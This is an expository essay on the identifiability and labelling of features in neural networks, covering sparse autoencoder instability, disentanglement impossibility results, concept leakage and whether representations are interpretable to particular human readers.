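A photograph is a nonlinear function of factors such as redness and size. If that function can be any smooth and invertible one, independence no longer identifies the factors, as Darmois showed by a construction in 1952. The construction starts with any number computed from the data, such as a ball's "large red" score $u$. The second number is the ball's percentile rank for $v$ among balls with exactly the same $u$. Within every such group the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the rank is independent of $u$, and the two numbers together determine the ball.

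Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999. It allows any observed variable to qualify as an independent component, a case that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd. Assuming non-Gaussian factors doesn't rule out the false components, because a further transformation can give them whatever individual distributions the analyst expects.

Many machine-learning researchers nevertheless hoped that networks would find the right factors from unlabelled images. Their goal was disentanglement, the property that each unit of a representation varies with at most one underlying factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ be two or more independent factors. Then there are infinitely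 many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Changing any one factor in $z$ therefore changes every factor in $f(z)$. The same images could have come from $z$ or, with the image-generating process adjusted to match, from $f(z)$. A method given only images receives the same input in both cases, so its output can't be disentangled with respect to both $z$ and $f(z)$.

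The proof turns the factors into independent standard Gaussians, whose joint distribution stays the same under rotation. Suppose redness and size are spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can replace each value with the point at the same percentile of a standard Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back to percentiles. A ball with redness 0.9 and size 0.2 moves to about (0.62, 0.07). A ball of the same size with redness 0.8 moves to about (0.50, 0.12), so changing one old number changes both new ones. The balls still fill the square evenly.

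Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data might have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. They tested whether the leading methods of the time did so by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of artificial images, using six methods, six settings per method and 50 random seeds. A random seed fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting weights. Because the factors behind each image were known, they could score every model for disentanglement.

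The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the seed accounted for the rest. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. They also found no reliable sign that disentangled representations helped later classifiers learn from fewer examples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the paper, adds that the scores don't always agree on which representations are disentangled.

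### Two sparse autoencoders on the same activations

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that only a few latents are active at once. This is the kind of extra assumption that makes the solution unique in the linear case. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that ICA closely resembles dictionary learning, the older statistical method behind SAEs, except that a dictionary has more components than measurements and allows for noise. Researchers had reason to hope that sparsity would determine a unique set of directions in a language model, and they can test this by training an SAE twice and comparing the results.

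Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The two training runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed. They then used an algorithm to pair the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximise their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle).

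By this standard the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30 per cent. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. A language model described one latent in the first SAE as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted well when the latent was active. The latent matched to it in the second SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction and had a vague description about characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE would have had no sign that the first latent was missing.

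The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. SAEs trained with the penalty described earlier, on the total strength of the active latents, agreed more than the newer TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input. Earlier work on GPT-2, using the older type and smaller dictionaries, had found more than 90 per cent overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses.

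Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and matched latents across runs using a looser rule that compared only their decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between.

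Because the unstable latents were active less often, the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one. This still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions than deleting the stable latents did. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents also more often referred to surface patterns, such as word fragments. A low percentage of shared latents therefore exaggerates how differently two SAEs account for what a model does, at least in GPT-2.

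The individual unstable directions rarely recurred, but together they filled much the same region of activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this as a choice of basis. In the ball-sorter, for example, two SAEs can both find the relevant plane, spanned by colour and size, while one puts its axes along $r$ and $s$ and the other along $u$ and $v$.

### Making the runs agree

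*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if any two independent training runs, given unlimited data, yield almost the same dictionary and almost the same latent strengths for each input, apart from the order and signs of the latents. Researchers can measure this agreement on a real model without knowing its true features.

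Two runs can learn the same dictionary and still describe an activation with different latents. Suppose both find directions of length 1 for colour, size and the diagonal between them. The small red ball is then 0.9 of colour plus 0.2 of size, or equally 0.7 of colour plus 0.28 of the diagonal. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, but the size latent is active only in the first. Nelson and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same inputs.

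They made three changes to the standard TopK SAE:

- **Negative strengths.** A single latent can cover a direction and its opposite, where earlier SAEs often spent two latents on the pair.
- **Nearly perpendicular directions.** An added penalty discourages overlap among directions that are likely to interact on the same input, such as colour and the diagonal in the example above.
- **A better encoder.** The encoder refines its choice of latents over five steps, instead of making it with a single weighted sum per latent.

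The main theorem guarantees near-identifiability when the reconstruction is accurate, interacting directions are nearly perpendicular, latents occur in varied combinations, and the latents' strengths vary enough within each combination.

On artificial data the changes worked very well. In the easier of two artificial datasets, two runs of a standard TopK SAE had an average dictionary similarity of 0.61, and their sets of active latents overlapped by 11 per cent. With all three changes, the figures rose to 0.999 and almost 100 per cent. Results on Pythia 160M were more mixed:

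| SAE trained on Pythia 160M | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 40% |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 63% |
| Perpendicularity penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 53% |
| Multi-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 38% |

Compared with the standard SAE, the most stable version was less accurate, and the most accurate version was slightly less stable on both measures of agreement in the table. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the design can represent the best solution but training fails to find it. Nobody yet has a language-model SAE that meets the definition.

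They describe run-to-run agreement as a bare minimum. If a network has one true set of features and two SAEs learn different sets, at least one SAE must be wrong. Agreement doesn't show that either is right, because both runs share a training objective and can make the same mistake. Suppose nearly all the red balls in a collection are also large. The sparsity penalty then favours a latent for "large red ball", and every run may learn it, although the network being studied computes redness and size separately. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly argue that a latent that recurs across dictionaries still needs a separate test of its description.

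### One unit, several labels

Even if every run found the same directions, someone would still have to name them. The usual method is to look at the inputs that activate a unit most, so the name depends on which inputs are available. For example, the rotated number $u$ increases with both redness and size. In a collection of balls that are all the same size, the reddest balls have the highest values of $u$, so an analyst labels it "red". Another analyst, working with equally red balls of different sizes, labels it "large". Each label predicts $u$ perfectly on the collection that produced it.

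Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, reported an effect of this kind in BERT, an early language model. For one neuron in its twelfth layer, the most activating sentences in a dataset of Quora questions seemed to share a simple theme, but those in other datasets suggested different themes. They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the fact that any common dataset covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. They advised researchers to use several datasets.

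New examples can also expose a wrong label on a latent. One published label in *SAEExplainer* (2026) was "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to fit that description did not activate the latent. It was active for the word "Hates" in film titles. Testing can resolve this kind of ambiguity because the two descriptions predict different activations.

A description can be true of a latent without identifying it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents from two language models that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82 per cent of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents, in both models and four kinds of component. Picking out one of 722 latents takes 9.5 bits of information, and a label supplied 6.65 bits on average.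 The remaining uncertainty is equivalent to an even choice among about seven latents.

Common tests can miss this problem because they check whether a description predicts when one latent is active, and "plural nouns" may pass that test for each of dozens of latents. McCann proposes, but has not run, a test with two texts. One activates the latent but not a similar latent, and the other does the reverse. A judge given only the description and the two texts has to say which text activates the latent. If the description fits both latents equally well, the judge should be right about half the time.

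McCann's figures probably overstate the problem for dictionaries in general, because the collection is weighted heavily towards grammatical number. Latents that share a label are also often related, and experts added notes such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages" that separate some of them. Still, a claim that a model "uses its plural-noun feature" is incomplete if a hundred latents have that label.

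Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *DECODE* that different language models often give contradictory explanations of the same SAE latent. Their software compares explanations from three models and treats agreement as a sign of reliability, much as social scientists check whether several people code an interview in the same way. Agreement among models, like agreement among seeds, can come from shared biases, so the researchers also consult separate scores and human judgement.

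### Rabbits, flies and small dark things

Better data would settle many of these disputes, but philosophers have argued that some ambiguities would survive any amount of data. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of a rabbit and momentary stages in a rabbit's life, so the linguist can't rule out these translations by pointing and asking. As *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) recounts, Quine accepted that a practical linguist would choose "rabbit" but denied that the choice had any objective basis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he held that nothing can ever settle what anyone, even a speaker of English, refers to with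 "rabbit".

Gareth Evans, another philosopher, objected in 1975 that words also combine with other words. A brown rabbit with one white foot has a white undetached part, so if "gavagai" meant such a part, speakers should be willing to call the foot a white gavagai. Quine's defenders can reinterpret "white" to compensate, for example as "part of a white animal". Similarly, changing what a number in a network stands for can require matching changes to what later layers compute. Examining more of the network narrows the possible interpretations, unless someone is willing to reinterpret everything at once.

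Philosophers often discuss a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are nearly always flies. The internal state that triggers the snap might represent flies, food, or anything small, dark and moving. This is the disjunction problem that the white ball under the red lamp raised earlier, but here an experiment does help. The frog also snaps at a lead pellet flicked past it, so the trigger is not specific to flies. The experiment doesn't show whether the frog mistook the pellet for a fly or correctly detected a small dark thing.

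Harding's three criteria for representation (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) help reject bad claims. If a probe can't recover redness from a layer, or if the network doesn't use that information, the claim that the layer represents redness fails. But in a collection where only red balls produce reddish light, the labels "red ball" and "reddish light" meet the information and use criteria equally well.

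Someone must decide what the number represents before the third criterion can separate the two, because that decision determines whether the white ball's reading was an error. We can use Harding's criteria to test a proposed property, but not to choose between properties that always occur together in the task.

Whether misrepresentation belongs on the list depends on what representation is supposed to explain. According to *Representation in large language models*, Harding included it because correct representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. The paper rejects the requirement, arguing that neither explains anything by itself. Unlike Harding, it also avoids tying representation to a particular task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the criterion as redundant for deciding when a model has beliefs. Theories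 that base representation on information also have to leave room for error. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing something required carrying such information, a state could never misrepresent, so these theories need either a looser link between representation and information or a looser notion of information.

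Some of these ambiguities matter much more in practice than others. A safety researcher needs to know whether a latent responds to deception or merely to the word "lie", and can test this with texts that contain one without the other. Someone monitoring a model doesn't need to choose between rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, because the choice would never change a prediction. The frog's case falls between these two, because the competing labels give the same predictions on familiar inputs but may give different ones on unfamiliar inputs, which are often the ones people most want to understand.

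### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

The impossibility results don't rule out using extra information to fix the coordinates, and later theorems show how to do it. One source of this information is change over time. Suppose a factory sends balls past the camera in long runs of one colour, while their sizes vary from one ball to the next. Redness then changes slowly and size quickly, and any mixture of the two behaves differently from either. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that such differences can identify independent factors even after an arbitrary smooth, invertible mixing. An observed extra variable can also identify the factors if it changes their distributions enough. The order and direction of the factors, and how each scale is stretched, remain undetermined.

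*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to trained networks in two steps. Identifiability theory implies that, under certain conditions, a network trained to classify inputs represents the underlying factors linearly, however complicated the inputs are. If each input contains only a few of these factors, sparse coding can then separate them. As an illustration, the researchers added a vision model's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum resembled the activations for a picture of both. Over ten examples, the match was statistically significant in the activations but not in the raw pixels.

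This is the most direct reply to the rotation problem, and its assumptions are explicit and open to dispute. The network must reach the best possible solution in training, every factor must matter for its task, and different combinations of factors must produce different activations. Klindt and colleagues say the idea that data come from a definite set of underlying factors is somewhat controversial. They also accept that the true factors are unknown in practice, so researchers must judge the recovered ones by measures of interpretability.

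Even a perfect theorem of this type would only let the ball-sorter's analyst identify the right axes as $r$ and $s$ rather than $u$ and $v$. It would not supply the label "redness", or determine whether that label should refer to red balls or reddish light when the two always occur together.

### Do models converge on the same representation?

Another reply, an empirical one, is that the choice of coordinates and labels may be less arbitrary than the examples suggest if many different networks arrive at the same representation. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, across different designs and even between images and text. They measured convergence by checking whether two models place the same items close together.

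*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) further predicts that if brains also approach this shared model, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like recordings of brain activity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is overwhelming evidence that networks converge with each other and with the brain, but no consensus on what they are converging to.

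The amount of convergence depends on how it is measured. One method lists each item's nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. Global methods compare the overall pattern of distances or the main directions of variation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, showed that larger models can score higher on such measures for reasons unrelated to shared structure. One cause is that researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores by comparing them with scores for randomly shuffled data. After the correction, global similarity largely stopped growing with model size, but neighbour overlap still grew. Larger models increasingly placed the same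 items near each other, but not at increasingly similar distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that the way the correction handles the maximum over layers can remove the global trend, so the trend's disappearance isn't good evidence against global convergence, which they consider an open question.

Tests on language models suggest a more modest form of convergence. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), concepts that share a topic clustered robustly in three of four models, but true synonyms with different wording did so in only one. This result is more consistent with the models having learned similar word co-occurrence statistics than with deep agreement about meaning, but the data can't rule out either explanation.

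Neighbour overlap also can't distinguish a set of axes from a rotated version of it. Turning the ball-sorter's axes by 45 degrees leaves every distance between balls unchanged, so the original and rotated networks have the same neighbours. They would count as perfectly converged, although only the original has numbers for redness and size. Rotation doesn't affect common measures of global similarity either. Convergence in this sense supports the view that models find real structure in their data, which counts against treating every description as equally good, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of axes within that structure.

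Agreement between models doesn't settle the labels either. A thousand frogs with identical visual systems would agree about what to snap at, but their agreement wouldn't reveal whether they represented flies or small dark things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* criticizes the Platonic hypothesis on these grounds, arguing that similarity between models may reflect a shared correlation rather than a shared subject. It recommends studying what each representation does in the whole system. That would help where the competing labels imply different uses. Where they don't, the person naming the unit has to choose, and will usually choose a word they already have.

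## Interpretable to whom: matching a person's concepts

Most definitions of interpretability don't specify who a representation should be interpretable to. The fullest attempt to do so is the framework Marconato and colleagues published in 2023. They define the goal as a representation that lets a machine communicate with one specific person. A representation achieves this if the person can name its units after their own concepts and the names keep their meaning.

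### Transferring names from a person to a machine

In the framework, factors in the world cause an input such as a photograph. A network encodes the photograph in its units $M_1, M_2, \dots$, and a person encodes it in named concepts $H_1, H_2, \dots$. The person's concepts needn't match the factors that produced the photograph. The biological processes that ripen an apple affect how it looks, but most people have no concept of them, while nearly everyone has a concept of redness. So a method that recovered the true factors perfectly could still leave a person with nothing they recognise.

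A person could transfer the names of their concepts to the machine's units if they had a knob for each concept and a display of the units. They would turn one knob, leave the others alone, and watch the display. In the ball-sorting network, turning up "redness" raises the first number and doesn't change the second, so the person calls the first number "redness". Turning up "size" changes only the second number, so they call that one "size".

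Marconato and colleagues call a representation aligned with a person's concepts if each unit that the person is supposed to read has the form

$$M_j = \mu_j(H_{\pi(j)}, N_j),$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out a single concept for unit $j$ and $N_j$ is independent noise. (This kind of concept alignment has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values.) There are two conditions:

- **Separation.** While the unit's own concept stays fixed, the unit doesn't respond to changes in any of the others.
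- **Monotonicity.** Averaged over the noise, the unit always rises as its concept increases, or always falls.

Each concept must also have at least one unit. Several units may share a concept, for example when one gives a temperature in Celsius and another gives it in Fahrenheit.

The activations left open which coordinate system to choose, and the definition settles this only for a given reader. If the ball-sorter's axes are rotated by 45 degrees, increasing redness raises $u$ and lowers $v$. A reader who thinks in terms of redness and size can't name either unit, so the rotated network fails the separation condition. People in a trade that had everyday words for $u$ and $v$ instead would find the rotated network readable and the original one confusing.

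The knob test also catches names attached to the wrong units. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a model with Latin-named concepts in which "unum" (one) corresponds to the English "zero" and "nulla" (none) to "one". The translation is consistent, so the model's predictions are unaffected, but anyone who reads the names literally will confuse the two. The remedy is to use a probe to find the closest English match for each concept and then swap the labels.

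### Why one concept per unit is not enough

Marconato and colleagues prove that separation is the same thing as disentanglement. A disentangled representation can still be unreadable, because disentanglement allows a unit to depend on its one concept in any way.

Suppose balls come in five sizes. The ball-sorter's first number still measures redness, but the second now gives these readings:

| Size of ball | 1 (smallest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (largest) |
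|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second number | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This number depends only on size, and every size has its own reading, so no information is missing. A later part of the network could unscramble it and sort the balls exactly as before. But a person who turns the size knob sees the reading fall, jump, fall and jump again, so the monotonicity condition rules this unit out. A change from 0.3 to 0.7 means that the ball is one size larger, while the smaller change from 0.5 to 0.7 means that it has gone from the smallest size to the largest.

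Monotonicity only roughly captures whether a person could understand a unit, and it is too lenient in some cases. The definition doesn't limit noise, so a unit could satisfy both conditions even if its output were almost entirely random, as long as the average rose slightly with ball size. A reader could learn almost nothing about any particular ball from such a unit. Monotonicity is also too strict in other cases, because it excludes a unit that responds only to medium-sized balls. That unit's response rises and then falls as size increases, yet most people would immediately recognize what it responds to.

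Marconato and colleagues deal with some of the strict cases by letting a block of units represent a block of concepts. Three units for "small", "medium" and "large" can then represent size together, and a distance and an angle can represent a position. The reader must be able to work out how the concepts map onto the units within each block, and they call such a mapping simulatable. This part of the definition concerns the reader most directly, but they give no formula for it because it depends on the person's knowledge and mental limits. In the preprint they suggest assessing it with user studies.

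They also don't claim that interpretability is only a matter of alignment. Someone who is confused, inattentive or overloaded may misread an explanation even if its concepts are perfectly aligned with their own. Perfect alignment isn't necessary either. People can communicate even when they use words slightly differently, and someone checking a classifier of ripe apples needs its "red" to mean red but may never need its "blue". How much misalignment is acceptable depends on the application.

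*Concept Alignment* (2024) cautions that even when a model's representation has a human-like structure, the model may not use the concepts in a human-like way. The knob test maps the person's concepts to the machine's units, so it provides no evidence about how the machine then uses those units.

### Concept leakage

Designers can build names into a network by training a concept bottleneck model on examples labelled with both concepts and final answers. As *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains, the model's output depends on the input only through its predicted concepts. A bird classifier might predict "striped wing" and "yellow bill", then use only those two predictions to predict the species. The units get their names from the training labels, so there seems to be no need to transfer names to them.

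The names can still be wrong, because a unit may carry information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call concept leakage. The standard example uses artificial images of a white shape, or sprite, on a black background. Researchers train a network to report each sprite's shape and size, with the sprite always in the centre, and then freeze the network. They then show it sprites near the top right and bottom left corners, and train a classifier to tell the two positions apart from the shape and size units alone. The classifier does better than chance, even though a sprite's shape and size are unrelated to its position.

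Suppose, for example, that the size unit reads 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for small, medium and large sprites in the centre. Because training included only centred sprites, the readings could be 0.02 too high near the top right and 0.02 too low near the bottom left. Rounding to the nearest of the three values would still give the right size every time, so checking accuracy against the labels would not reveal that the second decimal place depends on position.

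Leakage matters because it can make explanations wrong. If the unit called "red" also responds to a few blue objects, an explanation based on that unit may attribute a decision about a blue object to the object being red.

### What zero leakage proves

Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the concept units help to predict a label $Y$ that depends only on factors outside the named concepts, such as the sprite's position. Write $q$ for a predictor that uses the units and $r$ for one that ignores them. If each image always gives the same readings, the leakage is

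$$\Lambda = \max_q \mathbb{E}[\log q(Y \mid M)] - \max_r \mathbb{E}[\log r(Y)] = I(M; Y),$$

where the mutual information $I(M;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing the units reduces uncertainty about the label. In the general case, where readings may be noisy, they prove that $\Lambda$ is at least $I(M;Y)$ and at most $I(E;Y)$, where $E$ stands for the excluded factors.

They then infer that leakage can be zero only if the units contain no information about the excluded factors at all. This doesn't follow. They appeal to the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that if $Y$ depends on $M$ only by way of $E$, then $M$ can't tell us more about $Y$ than it tells us about $E$:

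$$I(M; Y) \le I(M; E).$$

The paper has this inequality backwards in both the September 2023 preprint and the journal version published two months later.

A counterexample is a slightly modified version of the sprite example in which each sprite is equally likely to be in any of the four corners and the label is "left" or "right". The second decimal of the size unit shows whether the sprite is in the upper or lower half, but not which side it is on. A classifier that predicts left or right from this unit can only guess, so leakage is zero even though the unit contains one bit of information about position.

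The converse does hold, and Marconato and colleagues prove separately that units with no information about the excluded factors have zero leakage. So aligned units don't leak, and any leakage above zero shows that a unit carries information about those factors. Zero leakage on one label doesn't rule out leakage on another. To rule out any information about position, a researcher can use position itself as the label, because $Y$ and $E$ are then the same and the two sides of the inequality are equal. The mistake doesn't affect the definition of alignment.

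### Does leakage make a model less interpretable?

Much of the literature assumes that it does. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed one score for leakage between the concepts and the final task and another for leakage between one concept and another, with guidelines for reducing both. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a blunter remedy, which is to turn each concept prediction into a yes or no before the model uses it. That would remove the information carried by the second decimal. It would also stop the model from doing any task for which the listed concepts aren't sufficient, and real lists of concepts rarely are.

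*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes the premise that leakage makes a model less interpretable. It examines a model with 22 activations tied to named concepts and 500 without concept supervision, which left plenty of room for information to bypass the named concepts. Traditional metrics did not show that leaky models were less interpretable. The paper concludes that when the concept list is incomplete, it is unclear under which definition leakage reduces interpretability, and that most claims of harm are therefore unfalsifiable.

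Name transfer is one such definition, and under it the answer depends on where the extra information goes. If it goes into the unit called "size", the unit's activation changes when the sprite moves, so the name is misleading. If it goes into 500 unnamed activations and does not affect the 22 named ones, the names remain accurate but explain only part of the decision. The paper defends partial explanations on the basis that experts give them too, which is reasonable as long as the reader knows the explanation is partial.

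### The same representation with different readers

The knob test makes the contrast between doctor and patient more exact. A unit in a diagnostic network might respond only to intraepithelial lesions. A pathologist has this concept, so they can turn its knob, see the unit respond and name it. A patient without the concept has no such knob. Their nearest one may be "something abnormal", and turning that would move dozens of units at once. So the test can show that the unit is interpretable to the pathologist but not to the patient.

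Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, make a similar point about the simplified inputs that many explanation methods use. People may think of a food as having "high sugar content" rather than 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams, so an explanation that uses ranges may suit them better than one that uses exact values. They note that the right choice is hard to automate because it often depends on the user and the application, and sometimes on the individual case.

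In place of individual people, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, proposed six roles that a person can have in relation to a machine-learning system. One of their examples is a lender that uses a model to assess loan applicants:

| Role | In the loan example | What they want to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender or an outside developer | How to make the system perform better |
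| Operator | Customer-facing staff | Whether they are giving the system the right information |
| Executor | Senior staff who set the rules | Whether the decisions are good ones |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why the decision went as it did, and how to change or contest it |
| Data-subject | Earlier applicants | How their personal data affects decisions about others |
| Examiner | Regulators and the ombudsman | Whether the system complies with the rules |

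These roles apply to whole systems, but they also matter for single units. In the bank's tiny network, a loan officer recognises $u = a + b$ as total debt. An applicant who wants a lower score would find it more useful to see card debt $a$ and student debt $b$ separately, because paying off a unit of card debt lowers the score by 3, while paying off a unit of student debt lowers it by only 1. The lender may prefer that the applicant not know this because, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, an applicant who understands the system well might be able to game it.

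A role doesn't determine what its holder knows, though. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for treating roles as fairly static and for conflating expertise with needs. An auditor, for example, may want the same fine detail as the engineer who built a model, without having the engineer's training. Roles can also be hard to assign. Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the doctor or the patient is the executor in a medical decision. To apply the knob test, a researcher needs to know the reader's actual concepts, and a label such as "regulator" or "patient" is only a rough guide to them.

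### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

This section has so far treated the reader's concepts as fixed, but readers can learn new ones. An ambitious test of this involved some of the world's best chess players and AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that probes can read many human chess concepts from the program's network, even though it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have.

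They represented each candidate concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activation space. To find one, they took a position and compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with inferior lines it had considered. They then searched for a sparse direction along which the activations for the preferred line scored higher at every step.

Most such directions are useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another machine. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions, trained it on some of those examples, and tested it on the rest. The weaker version learned the concept faster from these examples than from random positions. This filter eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second tested for novelty, keeping a concept only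 if directions drawn from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than directions drawn from human games. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved a new set based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to and gave no explanations in words.

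| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51, where "correct" means choosing AlphaZero's move. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses make a net gain of 11 puzzles, for which the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

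The researchers call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier or that the players may only have learned to look for stranger moves. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped to rule out these explanations. The researchers did make the equivalent comparison for the student network.

The concepts the players may have learned had no names. Schut and colleagues describe one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies. They concede that it may not be clear what the example positions for another concept have in common, yet one grandmaster's score on that concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. So a person may be able to use a machine's concept without having a word for it, which the name-transfer framework doesn't cover.

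Other learners may do less well. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people studied electrical circuits on their own, with explanations generated by a language model, or with short explanations written by experts, and then attempted two related problems. The language model's explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy being studied.

### New words, and whether a learner is a fixed standard

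In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin words for concepts that machines have and humans lack. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, a unit that tracked how positive or negative a text was. Hewitt and colleagues would give the neuron's concept a new label, such as sentiment with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that the concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

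One objection to inventing new words is that a long description in existing language can replace any of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may always be possible, but reply that people also need to combine concepts. Someone who has the word "house" can form "houseboat" and "courthouse", which would be hopeless with a paragraph in place of each word. Another objection is that humans and machines will come to share the same concepts as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues instead expect the concepts of superhuman systems to diverge from ours, because such systems can by definition do things that people don't yet know how to do.

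Their method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word. In one demonstration, the word stood for the model's own notion of a good response. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by asking models to describe in plain English what their new words meant. To check a description, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

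Some descriptions passed this check although they made no sense to people. The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms", meaning words that seem unrelated to a human reader but have a similar effect on the model. The check shows that a description works on the model, but finding out whether it means anything to people requires a human judge.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test of whether a person has understood a machine concept. A machine concept is any property whose value the machine determines, from "the model refuses to answer" to "neuron 1383 fires". The model teaches the person the concept, and the person then predicts its value on new examples. The test compares these predictions with the machine's actual values, which are a ground truth for the predictions but not for whether the concept is interpretable.

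Name transfer looks for units that match concepts the person already has, whereas this test lets the person learn to read the unit. That makes the standard less stable. Anyone can memorise the five readings of the scrambled size unit in a few minutes and then read it almost as easily as a monotonic one, although the unit hasn't changed. With unlimited time and patience, a reader could learn a great many units that nobody would now call interpretable, and "interpretable" would lose most of its use as a term.

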